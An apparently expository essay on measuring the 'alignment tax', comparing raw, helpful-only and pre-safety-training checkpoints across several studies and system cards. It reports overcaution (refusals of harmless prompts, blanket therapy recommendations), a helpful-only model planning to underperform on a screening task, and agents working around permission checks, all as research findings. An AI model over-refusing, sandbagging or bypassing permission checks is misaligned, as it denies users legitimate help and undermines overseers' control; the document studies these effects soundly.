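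Whether the raw model writes better or worse poetry than post-trained models depends on what the judges look for. West and Potts ran contests on four everyday topics, in which people compared short poems by the raw model and two post-trained ones. The raw model wrote the most original poem on all four topics and the most pleasant poem on none. It won one contest on overall preference, although its poems usually ranked low. The study is small, with five poems per model on each topic, but it suggests why preference training might make writing less original, since the judges' preferences correlated with pleasantness and hardly at all with originality.

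Some of these losses are easy to fix. An assistant that can run code doesn't need to invent random numbers, for instance. Predicting what people will do is harder to hand over to another program, and *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found that raw models have a large advantage at it. The study tested 120 pairs of raw and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games such as bargaining over money and the prisoner's dilemma. For each decision, it compared what the person did with the probabilities that the model gave to the options. The raw model predicted better in 213 of 235 usable comparisons.

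The result reversed when there was no history to consider. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Even in the bargaining games, they predicted the first round better, by 61 comparisons to 32, but they lost on later rounds by 82 to 4.

Shapira and colleagues think that alignment shifts a model's predictions towards behaviour that people approve of. This helps it predict simple one-off decisions, in which people behave roughly as textbooks recommend, but not long games, in which they bluff and retaliate. They argue that forgetting isn't the main cause, because a model that had only lost knowledge should have done worse everywhere. The reversal in the first round of the same games is good evidence for their view, since the players and rules were the same.

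Their raw models depended heavily on the prompt format. Each prompt ended with an unfinished line of structured data for the model to complete with a decision. With looser endings, the probability that raw models gave to the valid options fell from about 90% to below 10%. The researchers also dropped a comparison if either model gave too little probability to the valid options or if both predicted badly. This left about half of the 480 possible comparisons (120 pairs in each of four families of games). Raw models still won more of the comparisons under every other threshold the researchers tried, but the ratio of 213 to 22 applies only to cases in which the raw model was usable.

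Shapira and colleagues write that each pair isolates the effect of alignment. But they call any model with post-training "aligned", so their results can't show whether safety training or ordinary instruction tuning caused the loss. This matters little for social scientists who use models as stand-ins for human subjects. They could use the raw model instead, so the whole gap is a loss for them. They can only do so with open-weight models, though, because the makers of closed models rarely offer the raw versions.

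### Instruction data in pretraining

All of these comparisons assume that the baseline has only learned to predict ordinary text. That was roughly true of GPT-3, but it is doubtful for newer models. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people have posted many chatbot conversations online, and developers that gather web text will collect some of these conversations unless these are filtered out. Some developers also deliberately add instructions with good answers to the pretraining text, often towards the end of pretraining.

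In a similar early case, OpenAI added part of the GSM8K training set to GPT-4's pretraining text. GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and raw GPT-4 scored 92.0% on its test set, a figure OpenAI marked with an asterisk. Parts of another benchmark, BIG-bench, got in by accident, and OpenAI left it out of its results. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing else about how it put the data together, so outsiders can't tell how much more material of this kind the raw model had seen.

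The behaviour of later raw models also raises some suspicion that they were trained on chatbot transcripts. West and Potts gave raw Llama 3.1 a one-sentence instruction to generate a random number, and discarded only a small fraction of its outputs for failing to do so. GPT-3, by contrast, answered a request for a story with more requests. This is weak evidence, because the task was easy and the researchers adapted the prompt format to each model. The raw model's tendency to pick 7 is also ambiguous. It could have come from chatbot transcripts, but people asked for a random number also tend to pick 7, and the model was trained on plenty of human writing.

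This uncertainty affects some controls. To check that formatting did not explain their results, Shapira and colleagues gave the raw models prompts in the chat format of the raw models' aligned partners, which they say the raw models had never trained on. The raw models still won by about five to one. For recent models, only someone who has searched the pretraining text can be sure that it contained no chats in that format.

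Including instruction data in pretraining changes the measured tax even if the finished assistant stays the same. In the invented example, the raw model answered 55 questions correctly and the aligned model 74, a bonus of 19 points. Suppose the developer moves some of the instruction data into pretraining, and the next raw model answers 70 while the aligned model still answers 74. The bonus falls to 4 points, and someone comparing the two generations might conclude that alignment had become less useful, when the developer had only moved some of the training to an earlier stage.

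On tasks that reward variety, chatbot transcripts in the pretraining data could instead make the measured tax too small. If they make the raw model's answers more uniform, the baseline has already lost some variety before post-training starts.

An evaluator can quickly check the raw model by giving it questions without examples or chat formatting. If it regularly answers and then stops, it has already learned some of an assistant's behavior. A more reliable method is to choose a model whose developer has published the pretraining text and search that text for instructions and chatbot transcripts before running any tests.

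## Comparing with a helpful-only model

When the baseline is a helpful-only model, both models can follow instructions, so the number of chatbot transcripts in the pretraining text no longer matters. In the invented example, the remaining tax of 78 − 74 = 4 points comes only from making the model harmless, provided the two models differ in nothing else.

### Two ways to make one

It is cleaner to train the same pretrained model twice, once with the harmlessness data and once without. Each resulting model is then what the developer would have had by deciding at the outset to include or omit that data, rather than an altered copy of the other.

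The other way is to take a model that has already had safety training and train it to stop refusing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, the testing and safety report published with the model, describes its helpful-only versions as having their harmlessness safeguards "trained away". This avoids repeating the rest of post-training, but the additional training may itself reduce performance. If it lowered the helpful-only model's score by 2 points, the baseline in the example would fall from 78 to 76 and the measured tax from 4 to 2, even though the aligned model had not changed.

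Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that experts who tested the helpful-only version on weapons scenarios found that its first plans were too optimistic and some of its figures were guesses. Anthropic saw some of these faults in the released model too, but thinks they may be worse in the helpful-only version.

Timing can also distort the comparison. The helpful-only versions of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 both came from earlier snapshots, which Anthropic saved before training had finished. Anything the final model learned after that point raises the aligned score but not the baseline, so the tax looks smaller than it is. An aligned snapshot from the same point in training would make a fairer partner. (Outsiders also share open-weight models with the refusals removed, but the removal may have changed other things about the model as well.)

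### The first pairs

Bai and colleagues, who found almost no tax on large models when comparing them with raw models, also trained a helpful-only model. They collected two sets of human preferences. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and chose the better of two answers. For the harmlessness set, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers trained the helpful-only model on the helpfulness set alone and another assistant on both sets.

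To compare them, Bai and colleagues used Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. A crowdworker talked to two models at once and picked one of their answers at each turn. A model that leads by Δ points should win a share of these choices equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The assistant trained on both sets was much harder to provoke into harmful answers than the helpful-only one. It lost some helpfulness, though crowdworkers still found it very helpful.

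Some of that loss came from how the researchers had collected the data. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful answer at each turn, so the models could learn from the data what to avoid, but they saw few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. A model could score well by flatly refusing. Earlier in the project, many of the models recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure. The researchers partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training.

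The conflict also seemed milder in larger models. Bai and colleagues varied the weight given to harmlessness in training the preference model, which scores the assistant's answers. Raising this weight tenfold lowered the preference model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% at 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% at 52 billion. This is indirect evidence about the tax, because it concerns the preference model and not the assistant.

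Another weakness of Elo scores as a measure of the alignment tax is that they reflect what crowdworkers liked. The crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. They agreed with the researchers' choices only about 63% of the time. A model could therefore get a lower helpfulness score for not inventing a link, which most people wouldn't call a loss of performance.

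Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used the helpful-only model in training. They gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, then told it to criticise and rewrite its answers according to a short list of written principles. They trained a raw pretrained model on the rewritten answers, together with the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests. In the reinforcement learning that followed, an AI model judged which answers were less harmful, while humans still judged which were more helpful.

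Crowdworkers made 10,274 comparisons of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. The helpful-only model was again more helpful and more harmful than a model trained on human preferences for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Models trained with constitutional AI were less harmful than either at a given level of helpfulness. The amount of helpfulness lost by training for harmlessness therefore depends heavily on the training method, even with the same baseline.

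The gap in harmlessness between the two models trained on human preferences was much smaller than in the earlier study. The researchers think this was because they had newly instructed crowdworkers to choose, between two equally harmless answers, the one that explained its objections over the one that dodged the question. This probably raised the helpful-only model's harmlessness score and lowered the evasive model's. The crowdworkers also came from a different company, so the instructions may not be the whole explanation. Anyone comparing Elo gaps from different studies should check what the judges were told to reward.

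The models in this second pair were unusually well matched. Both started from a raw pretrained model, and all the reinforcement learning in the study used the same prompts. About 674,000 of the 1.28 million prompts were attempts to provoke harm, so the helpful-only model was also trained on harmful requests. It was presumably rewarded for helping with them, and it became more harmful as training went on. This makes it a good control for the effect of the reward. It is less representative of what a developer would get by ignoring safety, since that developer would have no reason to collect hundreds of thousands of harmful requests.

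### Leaving the safety data out of an open recipe

Researchers outside the large companies can make a helpful-only model more cheaply if the developer has published its training data. They can remove the safety examples and repeat the post-training, which costs far less than pretraining.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) describes an experiment of this type with the preference data that Bai and colleagues published. The researchers trained two versions of three small open models (GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B), one on only the helpful part of the data and one on all of it. The helpful-only versions refused 0%, 1% and 1% of unsafe prompts, and the versions trained on everything refused 61%, 44% and 62%. Leaving out the rest of the data therefore had the intended effect, but these figures do not measure a tax, because the training was meant to make the models refuse unsafe prompts.

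The alignment tax appears when a model refuses a harmless request. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes the extreme case, a model that is harmless because it refuses to be helpful. In the experiment with the three small models, the researchers suspected that the models had learned from the harmlessness data to associate certain words, such as the names of social groups, with harm. When they filtered the data to weaken this association, refusals fell in two of the models and barely changed in the third. Some of the tax therefore came from flaws in the data that a developer could fix.

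The amount of safety data also matters. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) compared versions of LLaMA, Meta's open-weight model, trained to follow instructions with different numbers of safety examples. All the versions answered general requests. The one with no safety examples also answered many unsafe requests, while the one with 2,000 was overcautious on more than half the questions in a test of exaggerated safety. An evaluator who only counted answers to general requests would have found no tax. But a test built to trigger overcaution contains far more borderline questions than most users ask, so its results don't show how often the model would be overcautious in ordinary use.

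In a helpful-only comparison, it is easy to leave out the wrong data or to attribute an unrelated effect to safety training. *Safer-Instruct* (2023) reports two attempts to make Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, safer. Both added training to a finished model, but they show why the contents of the data also matter for a helpful-only comparison. Alpaca scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, after training on the researchers' own safety data, but clearly lower after training on data from Bai and colleagues. The drop came partly from overcaution in role-playing and partly because the data encouraged the model to ask follow-up questions, which GPT-4 marked down. Asking follow-up questions has little to do with safety, so attributing the whole drop to harmlessness would overestimate the tax. Training both models on the helpful half of the data, and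 only one of them on the harmlessness half, would have separated the two effects.

The general training data can also contain unlabelled safety training. If an existing assistant wrote the example answers, some of them may be refusals, and a model trained on them will learn to refuse even after the researchers delete every file marked "safety". Researchers can check for this quickly by counting the model's refusals on unsafe prompts, as in the test of the three small models.

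A researcher also has to decide whether to replace the safety data removed from the helpful-only model's training set. Deleting it without replacement gives that model less training, and the comparison then shows the effect of adding the safety data. Replacing it with ordinary examples keeps the amount of training equal, and shows what the developer gave up by using safety examples instead. Bai and colleagues kept the total fixed at 42,000 comparisons when they varied the mixture for their preference models. Either choice is reasonable, but they can produce different taxes, particularly when the safety data makes up a large share of the total.

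### What developers use them for

Large developers build helpful-only models mainly to test for dangerous capabilities. A model that refuses every question about biological weapons will score zero on a test of weapons knowledge, and the developer can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has it but refuses to answer. The difference matters because someone might get past the refusals or steal the model's weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, lists at least two developers that had tested a helpful-only model. Others mentioned no such model or reported no dangerous-capability tests.

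Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 show where a helpful-only model is needed. Experts used the helpful-only version to look for ways the model could assist an attack. Anthropic also used it in trials that measured how much the model's help improved people's plans, and in automated tests on known biological weapons. Anthropic used the final model for automated tests on designing new biological sequences, and for tests of AI research, because it rarely refused those tasks. The company also gives some outside testers a version without harmlessness training.

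Mythos 5.1 isn't a helpful-only model, although it has fewer safeguards around it than Fable 5.1, which has the same weights. It has had harmlessness training, and it refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests in Anthropic's tests.

Scores from dangerous-capability tests are of little use for calculating a tax. In one test, Anthropic had models run simulated influence campaigns on social media. The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 had a median score of 29.5 out of 32 for a campaign to discourage people from voting and 28.5 for one to inflame social divisions. The fully trained model refused both tasks. If a refusal counts as zero, the formula gives taxes of 29.5 and 28.5 points, even though no legitimate customer has lost anything.

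To measure what customers lose, an evaluator needs scores for both the helpful-only and final versions on ordinary work such as mathematics, coding and writing. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives results for the final models unless it specifies otherwise. For Mythos 5, Anthropic says in a footnote that it did not directly compare the two versions, although it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. So there is no published figure for how much harmlessness training lowered Mythos 5's scores on ordinary work, even though Anthropic had a helpful-only version that could have served as the baseline.

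Outsiders can't build a helpful-only version of a closed model, so they have to rely on older and much smaller open models, or on raw pretrained models, with the problems described earlier. They also can't check whether a developer is understating how much performance is lost to safety training, or exaggerating it to justify doing less. A developer could fix this without releasing the helpful-only model by running its usual benchmarks on that model and publishing the scores next to the final model's.

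The missing comparison also affects judgements about danger. On one virology task, Anthropic reports a score of 0.81 for Mythos 5.1, just above the 0.80 that it treats as notable. Several scores in this group of tests came from the earlier helpful-only snapshot, and a difference of 0.02 between versions would be enough to move a result like this across that threshold. Someone who reads only the summary in the card could also mistake which version Anthropic tested, because it attributes all the results in its section to the final snapshot, while the detailed account that follows lists several tests that used the helpful-only one.

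Readers need to know how a model was tested as well as which version was used, because scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and other methods that testers use to get a model to show what it can do. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that none of the reports it examined fully described these methods. If testers worked harder to get good answers from the helpful-only version, as they might when looking for dangerous capabilities, that extra effort would account for some of the apparent tax.

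### What both models have already learned

A helpful-only model may already be partly aligned. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers who judged helpfulness that "lying isn't helpful", and asked them to reward only answers that were also honest. Their helpful-only assistant therefore had some training in honesty, as did the model it was compared with, which learned from the same data. If honesty lowers scores, for instance because an honest model admits ignorance when a lucky guess would have earned a mark, it lowers them for both models, and the measured tax leaves out that loss.

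Anthropic's tests suggest that modern helpful-only models keep much of the final model's good behaviour besides honesty. The company ran about 1,450 automated investigations on each version of Mythos 5, in which another AI model put it in situations that might bring out bad behaviour. The helpful-only version largely kept the final model's very low rate of harmful actions taken on its own initiative. One of the biggest changes was in consistency, since the helpful-only version would acknowledge that an AI shouldn't assist with misuse and then assist anyway. The low rate of harmful actions doesn't prove that helpfulness training taught the model restraint, because Anthropic had trained harmlessness out of a model that once had it, and some may have survived. The source of the restraint doesn't matter for measuring a tax, though, because both versions have it.

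The helpful-only model also showed a few traces of refusal. Anthropic had a model check 1,700 transcripts of it taking biological tests, and researchers reviewed the ones that were flagged. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing before deciding to do the task. In two more, it planned not to try very hard to get genetic sequences past safety screening. Anthropic doubts that this affected its conclusions much, and eight transcripts are under half a percent of the sample. If a helpful-only model had more of these traces, the baseline score would fall and the measured tax would be smaller.

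Comparing with a helpful-only model leaves out the effects of training that both models share, so it can understate or overstate the alignment tax, depending on whether that training lowers or raises performance. Suppose that, in the invented example, a model with no training in honesty would have guessed more often and answered 80 questions correctly. Training in honesty and harmlessness together would then lower the score by 80 − 74 = 6 points, but the helpful-only baseline would show only 4 of them. Training a model to pay attention to what the user meant usually raises scores. Someone who counts that as alignment could find an overall bonus instead of a tax, as often happens when the baseline is the raw pretrained model.

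If the question is only about refusals, it is not a fault that the helpful-only model shares honesty and instruction tuning with the aligned model. A developer who dropped safety training to win customers would almost certainly keep both, because customers want them, so the effects of anything the two models share should cancel out.

The defence is weaker for agents, which act for users through files, accounts and other tools. An agent that respects permission checks may finish fewer tasks than one that works around them, and this could tempt a developer under pressure to choose the second. If the helpful-only version has also learned to respect the checks, comparing it with the final model will show no loss from respecting them. Measuring that loss would require a baseline trained to complete the same tasks without any reward for staying within its permissions.

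## Comparing with the checkpoint before safety training

Developers save copies of a model as they train it. If safety training is a separate stage, the copy from just before that stage can serve as the baseline, so nobody has to train a helpful-only model or remove the refusals from a finished one. Outsiders can make the same comparison by safety-training an open-weight model themselves and testing it before and after. Several recent studies measure the alignment tax this way, and their results depend heavily on which saved copy they use as the baseline.

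### A reasoning model before and after

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) safety-trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had made it by training an instruction-tuned Qwen model on worked solutions to hard problems. The safety training consisted of five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals.

They did this twice, using a different set of refusals each time. In the SafeChain data, each answer contains long reasoning about the question before the refusal. In DirectRefusal, a set they built, the reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!" Each run took at most 15 minutes on eight high-end chips.

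The capability tests were AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). To measure safety, the researchers asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions and used another model to identify the harmful answers.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
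| Instruction-tuned Qwen | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B, the reasoning model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |

SafeChain's tax is 63.40 − 56.31 = 7.09 points when the baseline is the reasoning model. Measured against the instruction-tuned Qwen model, it is 40.76 − 56.31 = −15.55 points, a large bonus. DirectRefusal shows a tax against both baselines, 30.91 points for the reasoning model and 8.27 for the instruction-tuned one.

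### Choosing which stages to count

The two baselines disagree because they count different stages of training, and the taxes of successive stages add up, as in the first invented example. If a developer saves checkpoints 0 to n, and Φₖ is the score of checkpoint k, the tax of stage k is Φₖ₋₁ − Φₖ, and every score in between cancels out of the sum:

(Φ₀ − Φ₁) + (Φ₁ − Φ₂) + … + (Φₙ₋₁ − Φₙ) = Φ₀ − Φₙ.

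In the experiment, reasoning training had a tax of 40.76 − 63.40 = −22.64. The total tax relative to the instruction-tuned model is −15.55 after adding SafeChain's 7.09, or 8.27 after adding DirectRefusal's 30.91. Choosing a baseline therefore means choosing which training stages to count. A developer who has already decided to sell a reasoning model should count only the safety stage, because the reasoning training will happen anyway. A customer thinking of replacing the instruction-tuned model with the safety-trained reasoning model should count both stages.

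The rule holds for differences in points. Relative changes multiply instead of adding. Reasoning training multiplied the average score by 1.56 and SafeChain multiplied it by 0.89, so together they multiplied it by 1.38. The rule also fails for any definition that counts a gain as zero. The two stages would then have taxes of 0 and 7.09, but the tax over both together would be 0.

Huang and colleagues also tested a reasoning model from DeepSeek on GPQA, where the choice of baseline determines whether any tax appears. The instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 40.40, the DeepSeek model 55.56, and the DeepSeek model after DirectRefusal 40.40. The tax is therefore 15.16 points against the reasoning model and zero against the instruction-tuned one. On this test of 198 questions, safety training erased the reasoning model's lead of 30 correct answers over the instruction-tuned model.

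The first difference measures the effect of reasoning training only if the reasoning model was trained from the instruction-tuned one. Huang and colleagues write that all their reasoning models started from the instruction-tuned Qwen, but DeepSeek's own listing gives the raw Qwen2.5-32B as the starting point for its model. If the listing is right, the first difference compares two models trained separately from the same raw model.

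The tax of a training stage also depends on the model it starts from. The same 1,000 DirectRefusal examples lowered GPQA scores by 23.24 points for s1.1-32B, 15.16 for the DeepSeek model and 14.64 for a third reasoning model, LIMO. The tax measured for a safety dataset on one model may therefore differ on another model, or on the same model at a different point in its training.

### How safe the baseline is

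Reasoning training made the instruction-tuned model more capable but also much more harmful, raising its share of harmful answers from 16.70% to 60.40%. Starting from that reasoning checkpoint, SafeChain roughly halved the share to 30.80%, which is still nearly twice that of the instruction-tuned model.

It would therefore be misleading to credit the 15.55-point bonus to alignment, because the SafeChain model is more capable but less safe than the instruction-tuned model. Measuring an alignment tax requires a baseline that is less aligned than the system being tested. The instruction-tuned model doesn't meet that condition for SafeChain, but it does for DirectRefusal, which reduced harmful answers to 0.80%, so the 8.27-point loss is a real tax.

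Evaluators should report the baseline's safety alongside its capability. Without both, a reader can't tell whether safety training made the model safer as well as less capable. Safety training with SafeChain lowered LIMO's GPQA score by 8.08 points, yet its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

A developer can also use the safety scores to compare how much accuracy each method loses for a given gain in safety. For each percentage point of harmful answers that it removed from s1.1-32B, SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 0.24 points and DirectRefusal by 0.52. These are averages over reductions of different sizes, though, and removing the last few harmful answers may lower accuracy the most.

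A harmful score can be a crude measure. Huang and colleagues treat a request for the Spanish equivalent of the "f-word" as harmful. The reasoning model gave a suitable translation, and the judge labelled its answer as hate speech and offensive language. The SafeChain model also tried to answer but failed to produce the word, which looks more like lost ability than added caution.

### Models that researchers call "base"

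Readers often struggle to tell which stages a paper has counted, because papers use "base model" for whatever model their own training started from. Huang and colleagues use it for the instruction-tuned Qwen. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with theirs, uses it for s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model of the same kind. The second paper's "base model" is therefore one training stage later than the first's, and neither is a raw pretrained model.

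*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, by Sun and colleagues, has the more serious mismatch described earlier, because it defines the tax relative to a pretrained model but runs its experiments on instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen. The makers of both models had already given them some safety training. On StrongREJECT, a test of refusing harmful requests, Llama scored 56.59 before the researchers trained it and 97.27 after supervised training on their 10,000 safety examples. The experiments therefore measure the tax of a second round of safety training and miss any loss from the first.

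The table shows scores before the extra safety training, after supervised training, and after the preference training that followed it. The tax relative to the starting checkpoint is in brackets. IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, such as a limit on length, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Model | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.28 | 71.07 | 1.90 |
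| After supervised training | 57.12 (10.16) | 70.00 (1.07) | 0.72 (1.18) |
| After both | 43.25 (24.03) | 69.00 (2.07) | 0.28 (1.62) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.33 | 73.50 | 3.33 |
| After supervised training | 57.30 (7.03) | 72.00 (1.50) | 0.79 (2.54) |
| After both | 51.94 (12.39) | 72.14 (1.36) | 0.53 (2.80) |

By far the largest losses are in following instructions, which raw models mostly can't do. If Sun and colleagues had used the raw Llama model, as their definition requires, Llama's 24-point tax on IFEval would probably have been much smaller, and might even have been a gain. Their measurement is more useful than their definition for a developer who already has an instruction-tuned model and wants to make it safer.

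Kim and colleagues' description of their reference model has a similar problem. They ran their experiments on the same two instruction-tuned models, which they label "Base".

Their results also show that a loss during safety training need not come from the safety content. Training Llama on the full set of harmlessness preferences lowered its average on five general tests from 76.86 to 71.44, a tax of 5.42 points. Training it on a similar number of helpfulness preferences gave a tax of 5.35. For Qwen, the tax from helpfulness training was larger than the tax from harmlessness training, 2.31 points against 1.49. Comparing with the starting checkpoint measures the effect of the whole training stage, including any harm from further training on old or unsuitable data. To find the part due to harmlessness, a developer would also need a copy that had the same amount of other training.

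The two studies report different scores for the same baselines. On IFEval, Sun and colleagues measured 67.28 for the untouched Llama model and 64.33 for the untouched Qwen model, while Kim and colleagues measured 80.55 and 76.37. Differences in prompts or scoring rules could explain this. The gaps of 12 to 13 points are larger than most of the taxes in either study, so an evaluator who copied the baseline's score from another paper could easily get the sign of the tax wrong.

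### Attempts to shrink the tax

Sun and colleagues try to reduce the tax by changing the direction of each training step. Ordinarily, a step moves the weights opposite to the gradient, the direction in weight space along which the error rises fastest. If gᵢ is the gradient for a general skill, a small change Δθ in the weights changes the error on that skill by approximately the inner product ⟨gᵢ, Δθ⟩, which is zero when Δθ is at right angles to gᵢ.

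The researchers therefore calculate gradients on a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers, and remove the part of the safety gradient g that lies along them:

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg),

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general gradients. The approximation holds only for small steps, so they recalculate U every few steps. When they left it fixed during preference training of Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 1.50, compared with 3.35 when they updated it every five steps.

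After both stages of safety training, the method reduced the average tax over six capability tests from 6.26 to 1.41 points for Llama and from 5.13 to 1.90 for Qwen. Qwen's tax fell from 12.39 to 0.37 points on IFEval but rose from 1.36 to 2.86 on MMLU. The method also lengthened a supervised training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so it replaced part of the performance tax with a development tax.

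The paper's headline figure for Qwen, an "average performance gain" that rises from 33.98% to 42.74%, averages the relative changes on ten tests, four of which measure safety, so it doesn't measure the alignment tax. Before the researchers apply their method, a single safety test contributes about 31 of the 34 points, because the starting model scored only 16.00 on it and the trained model scored 65.80. Most of the rise to 42.74% comes from SimpleQA, where the score went from 0.53 to 3.03. Those 2.5 points are a large relative gain only because the starting model scored so low.

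Xie and colleagues change the training data instead. Huang and colleagues had found that SafeChain took only about one point off the DeepSeek model's GPQA score. Because SafeChain's answers came from another DeepSeek model, they guessed that training on text resembling a model's own writing does less damage. Xie and colleagues tested this by having s1.1-7B rewrite the safety examples in its own words, then training it on the rewritten versions. They averaged the results over four reasoning tests and three safety tests.

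| Model | Reasoning | Tax from s1.1-7B | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | | 82.8 |
| s1.1-7B | 57.8 | | 38.3 |
| After DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 39.3 | 99.5 |
| After rewritten DirectRefusal | 48.7 | 9.1 | 96.3 |

The paper's headline improvement of 30.2 points is the gap between the last two rows. The model still scored 9.1 points below its starting checkpoint. It scored 8.5 points above the instruction-tuned Qwen, though the difference varies greatly by test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the instruction-tuned model scored 57.4, s1.1-7B 28.7, and the final model 20.1. Counting the reasoning stage therefore raises the tax on that test from 8.6 to 37.3 points. The researchers stopped every answer at 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which may have lowered the scores of a model that reasons at length.

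In another experiment, Xie and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional ones. With the rewritten examples, the model averaged 59.2 on reasoning, a gain of 1.4 points, and gave 98.7% safe answers. With the original examples, it averaged 58.0, but its safety scores were identical to those of the starting model. Both runs avoided the tax on reasoning, but the second did so by teaching the model almost nothing about safety, which the reasoning scores alone don't show.

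The size of the original tax is uncertain. When Xie and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal training on s1.1-32B, with the same learning rate and number of passes as Huang and colleagues, they measured a tax of 18.2 points on MATH500. Huang and colleagues had measured 42.8. Both losses are substantial, but if a method appears to halve the tax in one laboratory, the apparent improvement might only reflect a difference of this kind.

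Kim and colleagues reduced the tax by selecting the least damaging 5% of the preference data. For Llama and harmlessness, this cut the tax from 5.42 points to 0.93. Choosing 5% at random cut it to 1.08, so nearly all of the reduction came from using less data. Selection made more difference to alignment than to the tax. The share of test pairs on which the model favoured the preferred answer rose by 10.82 points with the selected data, 7.00 with the random sample and 8.67 with the full data.

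### What "no tax" means

*SAVeR²*, by a different Sun and colleagues, describes its method as effectively eliminating the safety tax. The method uses reinforcement learning, which Huang and colleagues had not tried. A grading model rewards the reasoning model for assessing whether a request is harmful, keeping harmful content out of its reasoning and its answer, keeping the two consistent, and offering useful advice when it refuses. Each training step also includes mathematics, coding and general questions.

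Like the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, this one adjusts the safety gradient, but only when that gradient conflicts with the one for reasoning. If g_s is the safety gradient and g_r the reasoning gradient, the corrected version is

g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r.

When the inner product is positive, a step that improves safety should also improve reasoning, so the formula leaves the step unchanged. When it is negative, the formula removes the part of the step that conflicts with reasoning. This prevents a decline in reasoning only to a first approximation, and only on the training objective. The paper's proof allows small declines to accumulate over many steps, and it doesn't cover tests of skills that were absent from the reasoning data.

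The results are good, though "eliminating" is too strong a word for them. For a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the average over five capability tests went from 65.50 to 64.82, a tax of 0.68 points, while the average safety score rose from 44.03 to 92.80. The small average hides a fall from 39.76 to 33.73 on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. Small gains on three other tests offset less than half of that fall. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models showed small bonuses on average. On the largest model, with 671 billion parameters, the researchers report only one capability test, MMLU, on which the tax was 1.34 points. (With as few as 30 questions in one of the tests, chance could account for some of these differences.)

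"No tax" here means that the finished model roughly matched the starting one after extra training in reasoning. Without that training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.13 on LiveCodeBench, a tax of 9.63 points instead of 6.03. A developer may be happy to mix in reasoning data and accept the result, but measuring how much improvement the safety examples prevented requires the reasoning-only baseline described earlier.

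The five capability tests also don't measure refusals of harmless requests. The starting model refused 4.67% of the prompts it should have answered. The version of the 7-billion-parameter model whose safety scores match the paper's main results refused 47.67%. Adding harmless requests to the training cut this to 22.33%, which is still a tax of more than 17 points. Xie and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary DirectRefusal training, after which s1.1-7B answered only 49.8% of the harmless prompts in one test, down from 100%. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals than these tests produce, but anyone claiming "no tax" ought to specify whether the claim covers refusals of harmless requests.

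### When safety is not a separate stage

All these experiments add safety training to a model that someone else has finished. Large developers don't always add it as a separate last step. Huang and colleagues based their two-stage design on DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek describes the last stage of that model's training as improving helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining reasoning. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes another reasoning model, whose developers train separate experts in areas such as science and coding, fuse them into one model, and end with general reinforcement learning for both broad capability and alignment. In both cases a checkpoint exists from before the last stage, but comparing it with the final model would mix any safety tax with the gains from the other training.

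Safety training can also come before training in specialised skills. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage of instruction tuning that establishes safety boundaries and a second that adds science, programming and other specialised skills. The checkpoint from before safety training therefore lacks those skills, and comparing it with the finished model would show a gain in capability that has little to do with safety. Measuring only the first stage avoids this problem, but later training may weaken the safety gained in that stage, as reasoning training appears to have done in Qwen.

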